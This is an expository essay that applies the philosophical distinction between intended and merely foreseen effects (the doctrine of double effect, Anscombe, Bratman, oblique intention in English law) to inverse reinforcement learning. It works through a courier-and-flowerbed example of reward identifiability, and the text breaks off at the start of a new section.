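# Intended and merely foreseen effects in inverse reinforcement learning

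## Double effect and learning rewards from behaviour: the background

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. The learner records a person's behaviour, assumes that the person was pursuing their own goals roughly as well as they could, and looks for a reward function (a rule that scores what happens) under which the behaviour makes sense. One difficulty is that almost everything people do has more than one effect. A commuter who starts her car at six in the morning to get to work also wakes her neighbour, which she foresees but does not intend. A log of her mornings would contain both effects equally often, with nothing to indicate which one she wanted.

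Philosophers have a much older literature on the difference between effects an agent aims at and effects it merely foresees. Most of it is about when a person may cause harm, and its central idea is the doctrine of double effect.

### The doctrine of double effect

The core claim of the doctrine of double effect is that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing something good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*).

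Discussions of double effect usually start with a passage on self-defence by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill to save his own life. Aquinas disagreed in the *Summa Theologica* article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* He wrote that one act can have two effects, one that the agent intends and another that is "beside the intention". A man who fights off an attacker intends to stay alive, and the attacker's death is the other effect. Aquinas added that the force must be in proportion to the end, so a man who uses more violence than his defence requires acts unlawfully, even if his intention is good.

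Later moralists turned this into a checklist. Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), set out four conditions, all of which have to hold when someone foresees that an action will do both good and harm:

1. The action itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by way of the bad one.
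4. The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough, given how bad it is.

One of Mangan's illustrations is the story of Eleazar in the First Book of Maccabees. In battle, Eleazar saw a war elephant that he believed was carrying the enemy king. He got underneath it and stabbed it, foreseeing that it would fall on him. The elephant's fall killed him, but his death did not help bring it down. Mangan also reports a dispute over whether Aquinas held the doctrine. If "intend" in the passage covers only a person's ultimate goal, then Aquinas allowed a defender to kill as a means to safety, which the third condition forbids. Mangan argues that the word also covers means, but what should count as intended remains disputed.

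The example philosophers now use most often also comes from war. In *Morality and Consequences*, Jonathan Bennett describes two bomber pilots who each confidently expect their raid to kill ten thousand civilians. The terror bomber is trying to lower the enemy's morale by killing civilians. The tactical bomber is trying to destroy a factory, and he expects the raid to kill the people nearby. On the traditional view, terror bombing is never permissible, but tactical bombing sometimes is. Bennett points out how little separates the two men, since neither wants anyone dead for its own sake. The difference is that the terror bomber flies the raid partly because he expects it to kill civilians, while the same expectation plays no part in the tactical bomber's reasons.

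An end is an effect that an agent wants for its own sake. A means is an effect that the agent brings about because it helps to achieve an end. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient may hate doing it, but still does it on purpose. A foreseen side effect is one that the agent expects but pursues neither as an end nor as a means.

Only the doctrine's descriptive distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects matters for inferring what people want. Its verdicts on what is permissible are separate and much more contested. Bennett accepts as plainly true that one pilot intends the deaths and the other does not, but argues that he can find no reason why this should make a moral difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics hold that an agent's intentions bear on how well or badly the agent deliberated but not on whether the act was permissible,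 a view that lets someone reject the doctrine while still accepting the distinction.

Even the doctrine's defenders do not excuse a harm just because it is a side effect. The encyclopedia's example is a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. He may truthfully say that he intended only to relieve the pain and merely foresaw the death, but his act is still indefensible. Classifying an effect as foreseen but not intended describes the agent's plan without settling whether the plan was acceptable.

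### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function and a program learns behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, is optimal, and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. Two require the complete policy. The third works from a finite number of recorded examples, which is all a learner has when watching a real person.

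Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is related to the idea of "revealed preference" in economics, meaning preference inferred from choices. They list several uses of IRL, including studying animal behaviour and training machines for tasks where engineers can demonstrate good performance but cannot write a reward that reliably produces it.

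A study of taxi drivers illustrates the formal set-up. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving. They modelled each of about 300,000 road segments as a state, and each possible move from one segment to the next at an intersection as an action. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one piece of behaviour, here a single trip. The demonstrator is the person whose behaviour the learner observes, here the driver.

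A trip of several hundred segments is too detailed to score directly, so the researchers summarised each one by its features. They used 22, among them the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is then a weighted sum,

$$R(\xi) = \theta_1 f_1(\xi) + \theta_2 f_2(\xi) + \dots + \theta_n f_n(\xi),$$

where $f_k(\xi)$ is the amount of feature $k$ in the trajectory and the weight $\theta_k$ is the number saying how much the reward rises or falls with each unit of it. A negative weight makes the feature a cost. The learner can measure the features. It has to infer the weights.

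To do that it needs an assumption connecting weights to behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally, which fits real people badly: a taxi driver sometimes misses a turning, and a single wrong turn is enough to make a trip suboptimal. Ziebart and colleagues assumed instead that better routes are more probable without being certain. This is the noisily rational choice model, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

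$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{R(\xi')}}.$$

The denominator sums over all the trajectories open to the demonstrator, so that the probabilities add up to one. Routes with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and one extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by $e$, about 2.7. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average feature counts in the drivers' data. The researchers picked the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference among routes beyond what those averages require, and that distribution has this exponential form.

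A common variant multiplies the reward by a number $\beta$. With a large $\beta$ the demonstrator nearly always takes the best option, and with $\beta$ close to zero the choice is close to random. The version in Skalse and Abate, called Boltzmann rationality, also applies the formula to one action at a time. It scores each action by the expected reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. This can give different probabilities from applying the formula to whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first turning. Applied to whole routes, the formula gives each a probability of one third. Applied turn by turn, it gives a half to the route that branches off alone and a quarter to each of the other two. The versions agree when someone makes a single choice between two routes.

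Learning then means finding the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. On 7,403 trips kept back for testing, the most probable route under the fitted weights shared about 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. For a model in which drivers take the fastest route, the overlap was about 72%. So something besides travel time affected drivers' choices, and the fitted weights express turns and miles on different kinds of road as equivalent seconds of travel time.

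It is less clear how to interpret those weights. At the best fit, the average feature counts that the model predicts equal the averages in the data, and the procedure matches them in the same way for all 22 features. A mile of interstate counts the same whether the driver likes interstates or needed one to reach the airport. None of the features records what the driver was trying to do. Both founding papers also acknowledge that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything as the extreme case.

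### The courier and the flowerbed

A much smaller example than a city's taxis shows the problem. A courier has to bring a parcel to a door, and a flowerbed lies in the way. Crossing the bed takes 4 minutes and tramples it, while the path round it takes 7 minutes and harms nothing. The courier loses 1 unit of reward per minute. The learner is given this rate but not $w$, the weight that the courier puts on trampling the bed.

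| Route | Minutes | Beds trampled | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the flowerbed | 4 | 1 | $-4 + w$ |
| Round by the path | 7 | 0 | $-7$ |

The courier crosses the bed.

Under the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$, the probability of this depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which is $3 + w$:

$$P(\text{cross}) = \frac{e^{-4+w}}{e^{-4+w} + e^{-7}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(3+w)}}.$$

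Suppose there are three couriers. The first likes to see flowers trampled, with $w = 2$, and crosses the flowerbed with a probability of about 99%. The second is indifferent, with $w = 0$, and crosses with a probability of about 95%. The third dislikes trampling flowers, with $w = -2$, but he values saving three minutes more than the flowers and crosses with a probability of about 73%. All three are more likely to cross than not, so seeing a courier cross is not enough for the learner to identify which of the three he is.

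The courier may have wanted the flowers trampled, not cared about them, or disliked the damage but accepted it to save time. In these cases the weight $w$ is positive, zero or negative, respectively. The weight is not quite the same as the intention, since a positive $w$ fits both a courier who came to ruin the bed and one who came to deliver a parcel and enjoyed the damage on the way. But a learner that cannot get the sign of $w$ right is unlikely to get the intention right.

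The learner does not always need the answer. If its only job is to bring parcels to the same door, it can copy the courier and cross the bed, which is the best route under all three weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed this much more generally. Their algorithm produces behaviour that scores close to the expert's on the expert's own reward function, though it may never recover that function. Skalse and Abate reach a compatible result for the standard models of the demonstrator. Ambiguity in a learned reward does no harm as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment it came from, but the reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new one.

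Suppose that at the next house the path takes 5 minutes and the way across the bed takes 4. A robot with $w = -2$ keeps to the path, because saving a minute doesn't make up for trampling the flowers, while robots with $w = 0$ or $w = 2$ cross the bed. The robot with $w = -2$ behaves as one would expect of a person who minded the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise assumes that agents who regret causing a harm will tend to avoid it or keep it small. At a third house the path again takes 5 minutes, but the way across the bed takes 6. Now the robots with $w = 0$ and $w = -2$ both take the path. The robot with $w = 2$ scores the path at $-5$ and the bed at $-4$, so it takes an extra minute in order to trample the flowers. If the courier it learned from had a weight of $-2$, the robot is trampling flowers that the courier would have walked round.

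## Deciding what "intended" should mean for a learner

The courier who dislikes trampling flowers ($w = -2$) crosses the flower bed anyway, to save three minutes. Most people would probably say he didn't intend to trample it, but philosophers and lawyers have defined intention in ways that give different answers, and a learner's task depends on the definition. Some definitions require it to reconstruct the courier's reasons, while others require it only to work out what he expected to happen, so his likes and dislikes don't matter.

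### Reasons and plans

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. As Richter summarises her account in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)*, intentional actions are those people do for a reason, and it makes sense to ask about them, "Why did you do that?" The answer gives the intention with which the person acted.

Suppose someone asks the courier why he is walking across the garden, and he says, "To reach the door." Asked why he is going to the door, he says, "To deliver the parcel." Each answer redescribes the same walk in terms of something further he is doing. Thompson (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Intention*, points out that the answers reverse the order of the agent's reasoning, since a planner starts with the delivery and works back to the steps.

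The courier also knows he is trampling flowers, but he doesn't mention them in any of his answers, because trampling them is not how he gets to the door. In the usual phrase, his action is intentional under the description "crossing the garden" but not under "trampling the flowers", although both describe the same walk.

Anscombe, in *Intention* (second edition, 1963), adds that a man cannot be doing P in order that Q if he accepts that Q won't happen if he does P. If the courier comes to believe that the soil is soft and that crossing will take longer than the path, he can no longer be crossing to save time. But he can still be crossing to save time if he comes to believe that the flowers are plastic and will survive.

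A learner using this definition would have to recover a chain of steps linked by "in order to". A list of weights has no such links, and a log of the courier's route does not include his answers. Anscombe thinks some such chains must exist for there to be intentional action at all, but she rejects an Aristotelian argument that they must lead to a single final end. IRL doesn't need a single final end either. It puts everything on one scale, but a reward function can have several positive terms, and a chain could stop at any of them.

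The adverb "intentionally" applies more broadly than the verb "intend". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) adapts an example of Anscombe's in which a man pumps water into a house's cistern to earn his pay, and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisonous. According to the entry, he poisons the household intentionally even though he neither intends nor wants to harm anyone. Moral disapproval also makes people more likely to use the adverb. A learner that collected verdicts on whether someone acted "intentionally" would therefore not be measuring that person's aims.

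Michael Bratman starts from the fact that people plan, settling in advance on what they will do. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he notes that they sometimes settle on one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive, and he concludes that an intention is more than a combination of the two. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of partly filled-in plans and assigns intentions three roles.

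- An intention poses problems about means. Once the courier has decided to deliver the parcel by noon, he has to work out how.
- It screens out incompatible options. He turns down another job that would put him across town at noon.
- It guides him in keeping track of success. If the front gate is locked, he tries the back.

Trampling the flowers plays none of these roles for the courier who dislikes it. He doesn't think about how to trample them. If the owner offered to lay boards over the bed, he would not refuse on the grounds that they would save the flowers. If he misses a few flowers, he doesn't go back to trample them.

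This definition suits a learner better than Anscombe's because the three roles affect preparations, refusals, and what people do when something goes wrong, all of which an observer can see. But a single crossing on a dry day with the gate open shows none of these, so the learner would need to watch for longer, or on a day when the plan goes wrong.

### Intention as foresight

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick preferred a much wider definition. He argued in *Methods of Ethics* that, for exact moral or legal discussion, it is best to count as intended all the consequences that the agent foresees as certain or probable. He reasoned that people cannot escape blame for a bad consequence they foresaw by pleading that they did not desire it, since they chose it along with the consequences they did desire.

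By this definition, all three couriers intended to trample the bed, however they felt about it. This makes the learner's task much easier, because it only has to establish that the courier could see the flowers and understood what boots do to them. But it learns nothing about whether to trample flowers at the next house, which was the purpose of inferring intent.

Sidgwick kept the distinction by using the word "motive" for the foreseen consequences that the agent desires. A man who commits perjury to save his parent's life has a wrong intention and a good motive. So a learner using Sidgwick's vocabulary would still have to separate what the courier wanted from what he put up with, but it would be looking for his motives rather than his intentions.

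English criminal law has a narrower version of the same idea, called oblique intention. It is a person's state of mind towards a virtually certain side effect of what they directly intend. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) takes an example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes.

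In the leading case, *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that Woollin had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. At one point the trial judge told the jury that they could find an intention to injure if Woollin must have realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords, then the highest court, quashed that conviction and substituted manslaughter because a substantial risk was too low a threshold. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, kept the test of virtual certainty from an earlier case and summarised its effect as "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result."

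The direction judges give juries is more guarded. Under it, jurors are *not entitled* to find intention unless death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant appreciated this. That leaves open whether foresight amounts to intention or is only strong evidence of it. According to a case summary from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, the court in a later appeal held that a trial judge had gone too far by telling jurors they could find intent proved if the defendants had appreciated that death was virtually certain. The court added that, once the threshold is as high as virtual certainty, a rule of evidence and a rule of law differ very little.

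What a learner should infer depends on whether foresight is only evidence of an aim or is what intention consists in. On the first view, the courier's knowledge that he would crush the flowers should only slightly raise the learner's estimate that he wanted to, since every courier who takes that route knows the same thing. On the second view, his knowledge is enough to establish that he intended to crush them.

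The legal threshold would also be odd to build into a learner. In *Hyam* (1975), a woman set fire to her rival's house and killed the rival's children. Three of the Law Lords upheld her murder conviction, each using a different test: that she foresaw death or serious injury as highly probable, as probable, or as a serious risk. Courts have changed the threshold according to where they want to separate murder from manslaughter. Lord Steyn remarked that "intent" does not necessarily mean the same thing in every part of the criminal law.

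Ashton notes that oblique intention is attractive in practice because a court can find it without identifying what the defendant was directly aiming at. In IRL terms, the court can skip the reward function and ask only about beliefs. Ashton takes one exception from the lawyer J. C. Smith, who thought that a definition should not count someone as obliquely intending a result that it was his purpose to avoid. For example, a father throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injury, because the child will otherwise die. To apply the exception, a court has to know something about the father's purpose.

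### Crushing the stems and killing the flowers

Definitions based on reasons or plans have their own difficulty, which a small change to the courier's garden shows. Suppose the flowerbed is deep mud and the courier can cross it in 4 minutes by treading the flowers flat and walking on the mat of stems. Crossing bare mud would take 9 minutes, and he would have used the path instead. He now intends to crush the stems, because he needs them to hold him up, but it is unclear whether he also intends to kill the flowers.

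The plants' death is no use to him, since his plan would have worked just as well if they had sprung up again behind him. Still, it sounds like a quibble to claim that he meant to crush every stem under his boots and merely foresaw that the plants would die.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, explains it using a definition adapted from Bennett, on which an agent intends the expected consequences that explain why the agent acts and merely foresees the others. Suppose someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley to stop it before it kills five people. The belief that the man's body will stop the trolley explains the push. His injuries don't, so on this definition the pusher does not intend them. This is embarrassing for defenders of double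 effect, who use the case as a standard example of intended harm. Similarly, Bennett describes a bomber who could say that he doesn't intend to kill civilians, because he only needs them to *seem* dead for long enough to break the enemy's morale.

Some replies count anything close enough to the intended means as intended too. On one version, crushing the stems and killing the flowers are the same act under two descriptions, so anyone who intends one intends the other. But this version counts too much as intended. If a bystander switches the trolley onto a side track where it kills one man, switching the trolley and killing him are also the same act, so the bystander would intend his death, which is supposed to be a side effect.

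William Fitzpatrick's version depends on whether one state of affairs causes the other or constitutes it. Having your skull crushed is itself the harm, whereas moving a switch causes harm as a separate event. The distinction is harder to draw in a garden. Being crushed flat may constitute a seedling's destruction, but a perennial that dies back to the root may regrow.

Other philosophers define what is intended by what the agent actually has in mind. Alison Hills, whom Fitzpatrick quotes, argues that a person can intend one thing and not another, however close the two are. A bomber may intend to destroy the ball-bearing factory without intending to destroy the largest factory in the city, even when they are the same building. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the problem has not been clearly resolved.

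In his reply, Warren Quinn was willing to grant that the bomber in Bennett's example does not intend the harm. He asked instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and whether harm comes to them from it. Quinn called this direct agency, and it does not require the harm itself to be useful. The man on the footbridge has to be there for the plan to work, but the five would be saved just as well if the side track were empty.

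Quinn was writing about people, but his distinction also applies to the flowers. The courier makes use of them on the mud but not on dry ground, where bare soil would serve him as well. This distinguishes the two crossings without settling whether he intended any plant to die. Fitzpatrick argues that Quinn's version also fits experiments on people's moral judgments better than its rivals do, though those experiments are evidence about how people judge an action rather than about what the person doing it wants.

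In IRL the closeness problem comes back in the choice of features, before any learning starts. The courier's reward so far has had one feature for the damage, "beds trampled", and one weight, $w$. An engineer could instead record two, "beds crushed" and "beds killed", with weights $\theta_c$ and $\theta_d$. The reward for crossing is then

$$R(\text{cross}) = -4 + \theta_c + \theta_d.$$

If crushed flowers always die, the two features have the same value on every recorded trip, and only the sum of their weights affects the courier's choices. A total of $-2$ could come entirely from dislike of crushing plants or entirely from dislike of killing them.

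The difference matters when the robot reaches a bed of creeping thyme, which recovers after people walk on it. Suppose crossing takes 4 minutes and the path takes 5. With $\theta_c = -2$ and $\theta_d = 0$, the robot scores the crossing at $-6$ and keeps to the path. With $\theta_c = 0$ and $\theta_d = -2$, it scores the crossing at $-4$ and walks over the thyme. If the robot has only one feature, the way the engineer measured "trampled" decides this question about the courier's preferences. The robot keeps to the path if the engineer used a photograph of flattened plants taken straight afterwards, and crosses if the engineer counted dead plants a week later.

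Quinn's distinction does not remove this choice. An engineer could add a feature for whether the plants bore the courier's weight, but only someone who already understood how he crossed the mud would think to add it.

### Being intended and being valued

Whether someone intends an effect is one question, and whether they like it is another. All four combinations of the answers occur.

| Effect | Intended? | Liked? | Weight |
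|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | Yes, as an end | Yes | Positive |
| Loved hedge cut to let in light | Yes, as a means | No | Negative |
| Flowers trampled | No | No | Negative |
| Exercise gained on the walk | No | Yes | Positive |

The parcel is the easy case, and the trampled flowers are a tolerated loss. The hedge is harder. Its owner loves it, but it keeps her front room dark. She puts a weight of $-3$ on losing the hedge and $+5$ on having light in the room, so cutting scores 2 and leaving the hedge alone scores 0. She buys shears, sets aside a Saturday and, if the room is still dim after the first pass, cuts more. She shows all of Bratman's signs of intending to cut the hedge, even though she regrets it throughout.

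In law, too, people can intend what they do not want. Ashton cites a 1960 case in which a man tried to expose corruption by bribing a mayor. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, since the bribe was his chosen means, whatever he thought of corruption.

A learner that treated "on purpose" as a sign of "liked" would badly misjudge how the owner felt about cutting the hedge. So would a learner whose designer had left indoor light out of the features. It could explain her choice only by her feelings about the hedge, so it would credit the whole advantage of 2 units to the cutting and infer a weight of $+2$ instead of $-3$. A gardening robot with that reward would cut down hedges outside rooms that were already bright.

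The exercise is the most disputed of the four. Suppose the courier is walking to the door to deliver a parcel but also likes the exercise. Sidgwick doubted that anyone could keep such a desire out of an action. He wrote that a man can resolve to aim at one end, but cannot at the same time resolve not to aim at another end that he desires and expects the same action to promote. On this view, exercise is one of the courier's motives whenever he walks, whether or not he thinks of himself as out for exercise.

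The philosopher Frances Kamm distinguishes acting *in order to* produce an effect from acting *because* it will occur. In her example, a host wants to give a party so that everyone can have fun, but she would not give it if she had to clean up alone afterwards. She goes ahead because she expects her friends to feel indebted and help. She does not give the party in order to make them feel indebted, and she may even be sorry that they will.

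The courier can be in the same position. Suppose he can turn the job down. Delivering the parcel is worth 5 units to him, the exercise is worth 3, and the seven-minute walk is worth −7.

| What the walk would bring | Reward |
|---|---|
| Parcel delivered and exercise | $5 + 3 - 7 = 1$ |
| Parcel delivered only | $5 - 7 = -2$ |
| Exercise only | $3 - 7 = -4$ |

Staying at home scores 0, so he takes the job, and he would not have taken it without the exercise. He goes because the walk will give him exercise, but that does not mean he goes in order to get it. If he loses his way, he looks for the house, not for a steeper hill that would give him more exercise. So Sidgwick can be right that the exercise helps to motivate him, and Kamm can be right that it need not be his aim.

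But the arithmetic is the same for the parcel and the exercise, since he would stay at home if either were missing. Another man with the same rewards might have gone out for exercise and taken the parcel along to make the trip worthwhile. The two men differ in which effect each has organised his plan around.

### From rewards to intentions

The facts that decide what someone intended are usually easier to find, but they still lie outside the reward function. We can see this by keeping a courier's reward weights fixed and changing everything else.

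The first change is to the causal model, meaning the account of what causes what. The courier with $w = -2$ crosses a dry bed in one garden and a muddy one in another. Both crossings take 4 minutes and trample one bed, so both score $-6$, against $-7$ for the path. The reward function is the same in both gardens, but the trampling is a side effect of crossing the dry bed and a means of crossing the muddy one.

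What the courier intends or foresees also depends on what he believes. If snow covers the garden bed and he takes it for lawn, he neither intends nor foresees the damage, though he dislikes it as much as ever. A person can also intend an outcome that he doesn't expect or that never happens. Ashton describes an assassin who intends to hit his target but shoots from so far away that he expects to miss. A courier who knocks at an empty house intended to deliver a parcel, but the record of his trip contains no delivery.

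The courier who enjoys trampling flowers, with $w = 2$, also faces different options at different houses. At the first house, crossing the bed saves three minutes, so he would cross even if he didn't care about the flowers. If he is taking the quickest way to the door, the trampling is a welcome side effect. At the third house, crossing takes a minute longer than the path, and its only advantage for him is the damage. The weight is 2 at both houses, but he crosses in order to trample the flowers only at the third.

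A person's intentions therefore follow from the reward function together with a causal model, the person's beliefs and the options that were open, so nobody can infer them from the reward function alone. Ashton's list of what an agent needs before it can intend anything is similar, with a choice of actions, its own causal model and some preferences about the future, but it also includes plans. The man out for exercise and the man out to deliver a parcel show why plans belong on the list. This fits Bratman's view that desires and beliefs don't add up to an intention. But for the hedge, and for the flowers in either garden, the reward, causal model, beliefs and options are enough to determine what was intended.

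Which of these a learner should try to recover depends on what the learner is for. A robot that will make deliveries at new houses needs the weights. The man with $w = -2$ and the man with $w = 2$ can both cross the first, dry bed just to save time, without intending to trample anything, so knowing their intentions would not help the robot predict that they will take different routes at the next house.

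This also rules out building the reward by keeping the effects the demonstrator intended and deleting the others. Deleting the trampled flowers as unintended would set $w$ to zero, and the robot would cross beds that the courier would have walked round. Rewarding hedge-cutting because the hedge's owner did it on purpose would produce the robot that cuts hedges outside bright rooms.

Explaining an action requires knowing the intentions behind it. If the owner of the flowerbed wants to know why her flowers are dead, a weight of $-2$ doesn't explain much. She needs to know that the courier was trying to save three minutes, and whether the flowers were any use to him in doing so. Assigning blame usually requires knowing the intentions too, at least for anyone who accepts the doctrine of double effect, but blame may also depend on beliefs. Woollin's case depended on how certain he had been that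 he would cause serious harm, not on whether he wanted to.

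## Working out what trajectories alone can settle

Suppose only what the courier wants is unknown. The learner has an accurate description of the garden, of his beliefs about it and of how reliably he picks the better option, and it can observe him on any number of mornings. Identifiability concerns whether unlimited data of this kind would single out the true reward or only a set of rewards that contains it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call that set the feasible set. The learner can still distinguish something the courier dislikes but tolerates from something he likes if all the rewards in the feasible set agree on which it is, but often they don't.

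### What one choice rules out

In the garden where the bed takes 4 minutes and the path takes 7, suppose the courier always takes the option with the higher reward. He crosses the bed, so

$$-4 + w \ge -7, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w \ge -3.$$

Both routes end at the door, so the value of the delivery doesn't affect the choice between them. Trampling the flowers lowers his reward by at most 3 units, the amount he gained by saving three minutes. This rules out a courier with $w = -10$, who would have gone round.

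The crossing gives only a lower bound on the weight, so $-3$ fits, and so do 0 and 1,000. Watching him cross on a thousand more mornings adds nothing, since an exact maximiser with a strict preference makes the same choice every time. Accepting a side effect for some gain shows that the agent's dislike of it is no bigger than the gain, but it can't show that he dislikes it at all. A refusal can show this, because if he had taken the path, the learner would know that $w \le -3$, and so that he minds.

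The bound also limits only the weight of flowers relative to minutes. We can state it in units of reward only because the learner is given in advance that each minute lowers the courier's reward by 1. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists rescaling among the standard sources of ambiguity, because multiplying a whole reward function by a positive number doesn't change the best behaviour.

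Weaker assumptions about the courier loosen the bound. Lazzati and Metelli's table includes a demonstrator who comes within some margin $t$ of the best available reward. For the courier, this gives $w \ge -3 - t$, so a margin of 1 unit allows weights as low as $-4$.

Oddly, a courier who makes mistakes gives away more than one who doesn't. Under the noisily rational choice model with $\beta = 1$, if he crosses on a share $p$ of mornings, then

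$$3 + w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A share of 73% gives $3 + w = 1$, so $w = -2$. The learner now has a value for $w$ instead of only a bound, and a thousand mornings would determine it to within about 0.14 either way. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a similar result for people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories. Noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity than perfect ones, because the error rate shows how much better one option is, not only which is better. They warn that this relies very heavily on the exact form of the noise. A learner with the wrong $\beta$ would infer a different weight from the same 73%.

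### Effects that always come together

All of this depended on the path, which let the courier deliver his parcel without trampling anything. Without such an option, the learner can infer much less from the trajectories, as with the crushed and killed flowers.

Suppose that two features, $f_j$ and $f_k$, take the same value on every trajectory open to the demonstrator. Their joint contribution to the reward of any trajectory $\xi$ is

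$$\theta_j f_j(\xi) + \theta_k f_k(\xi) = (\theta_j + \theta_k)\, f_j(\xi).$$

The reward depends on the two weights only through their sum, so adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other leaves every trajectory's reward unchanged. Each trajectory's probability under the choice model is then unchanged too, and so is the likelihood of any record of behaviour, however long. An exact maximiser's best option also stays the same.

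Now suppose that the only route to the door crosses the bed and takes 4 minutes, and that the courier chooses each morning between making the delivery and staying at home, which scores 0. A dutiful courier values a delivery at 10 and trampling at $-4$, while a vandal values them at 2 and $+4$. After the 4 minutes are deducted, both score the trip at 2, so with $\beta = 1$ both set out on about 88% of mornings.

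If $d$ is the value of the delivery, every pair of weights with $d + w = 6$ predicts the same 88%. One such pair ($d = 6$, $w = 0$) describes a man who doesn't care about flowers, and another ($d = -1$, $w = 7$) describes one who dislikes making deliveries and comes for the flowers. So even unlimited data would determine the sum exactly but not the sign of either weight.

The two men part company as soon as their options change.

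| Situation | Option | Dutiful courier | Vandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only way in crosses the bed | Deliver | $10 - 4 - 4 = 2$ | $2 + 4 - 4 = 2$ |
| Garden with a clean 7-minute path | Across the bed | $10 - 4 - 4 = 2$ | $2 + 4 - 4 = 2$ |
| Garden with a clean 7-minute path | Round by the path | $10 - 7 = 3$ | $2 - 7 = -5$ |
| No parcel, a bed 3 minutes away | Go and trample it | $-4 - 3 = -7$ | $4 - 3 = 1$ |

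The dutiful courier and the vandal behave differently when there is a path, because the courier takes it while the vandal still crosses the flower bed. They also differ on a day with no parcel, when the courier stays at home and the vandal goes out to trample flowers. A robot that had learned the wrong man's weights would match its demonstrator perfectly until one of these situations arose.

Lazzati and Metelli observe that most reward-learning methods take an arbitrary member of the feasible set and then treat it as the truth. Suppose, for example, that a learner uses the same maximum-entropy procedure as the taxi researchers. It starts with $d$ and $w$ at zero and repeatedly adjusts each weight according to the gap between the observed amount of its feature and the amount the model predicts. Each trip delivers one parcel and tramples one bed, so the two gaps are always equal, and the weights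 rise together until they stop at 3 each. If the demonstrator was the dutiful courier, the learner has replaced a penalty of 4 for trampling with a reward of 3. In the garden with the path, a robot with these weights scores crossing the bed at 2 and taking the path at $-4$, so it crosses the bed.

The set of options matters here, and the log of trips may not show it. An exact maximiser with $w = -2$ also crosses the bed every time in the original garden, so his log pairs each delivery with a trampled bed, just as it would if there were no path. The learner's bound therefore depends on the information that a path was available, even though he never took it.

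The engineer's list of options can also be too short. The courier might be able to cross the bed, turn round at the door and go home with the parcel. The vandal scores that at 0 and the dutiful courier at $-8$. With $\beta = 1$, the vandal would do it on about 11% of mornings and the dutiful courier on about one in 25,000, so an observer who watched for enough mornings could tell them apart. If both men were exact maximisers, neither would ever do it. The learner could then conclude only that the delivery's value to each man is at least zero, which wouldn't distinguish them.

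Perfect pairing is the simplest case of a more general condition. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) uses a table with a row for each possible trajectory and a column for each combination of state and action. Each entry counts how often that combination occurs in the trajectory. If the learner knows the total reward of every trajectory, finding the reward of each combination means solving linear equations. With a single starting state and no discounting of later rewards, the solution is unique exactly when the table's rank (the largest number of rows none of which is a weighted sum of the others) equals the number of columns.

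The same test works for features. Suppose the columns count deliveries and trampled beds. Staying at home gives the row (0, 0) and crossing gives (1, 1), so the matrix has rank 1 with two unknowns. A clean path adds the row (1, 0) and brings the rank to 2. The test also detects groups of effects that can't be separated even though no two of their columns match. If every trip delivers either one letter or one parcel, the number of trips always equals letters plus parcels, so a learner with a weight for each of the three could move value from trips to letters and parcels together.

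### Paying for a milestone and charging it back

So far the ambiguity has been about which effect deserves the credit. Another ambiguity, about when in the sequence the credit arrives, bears directly on the difference between means and ends.

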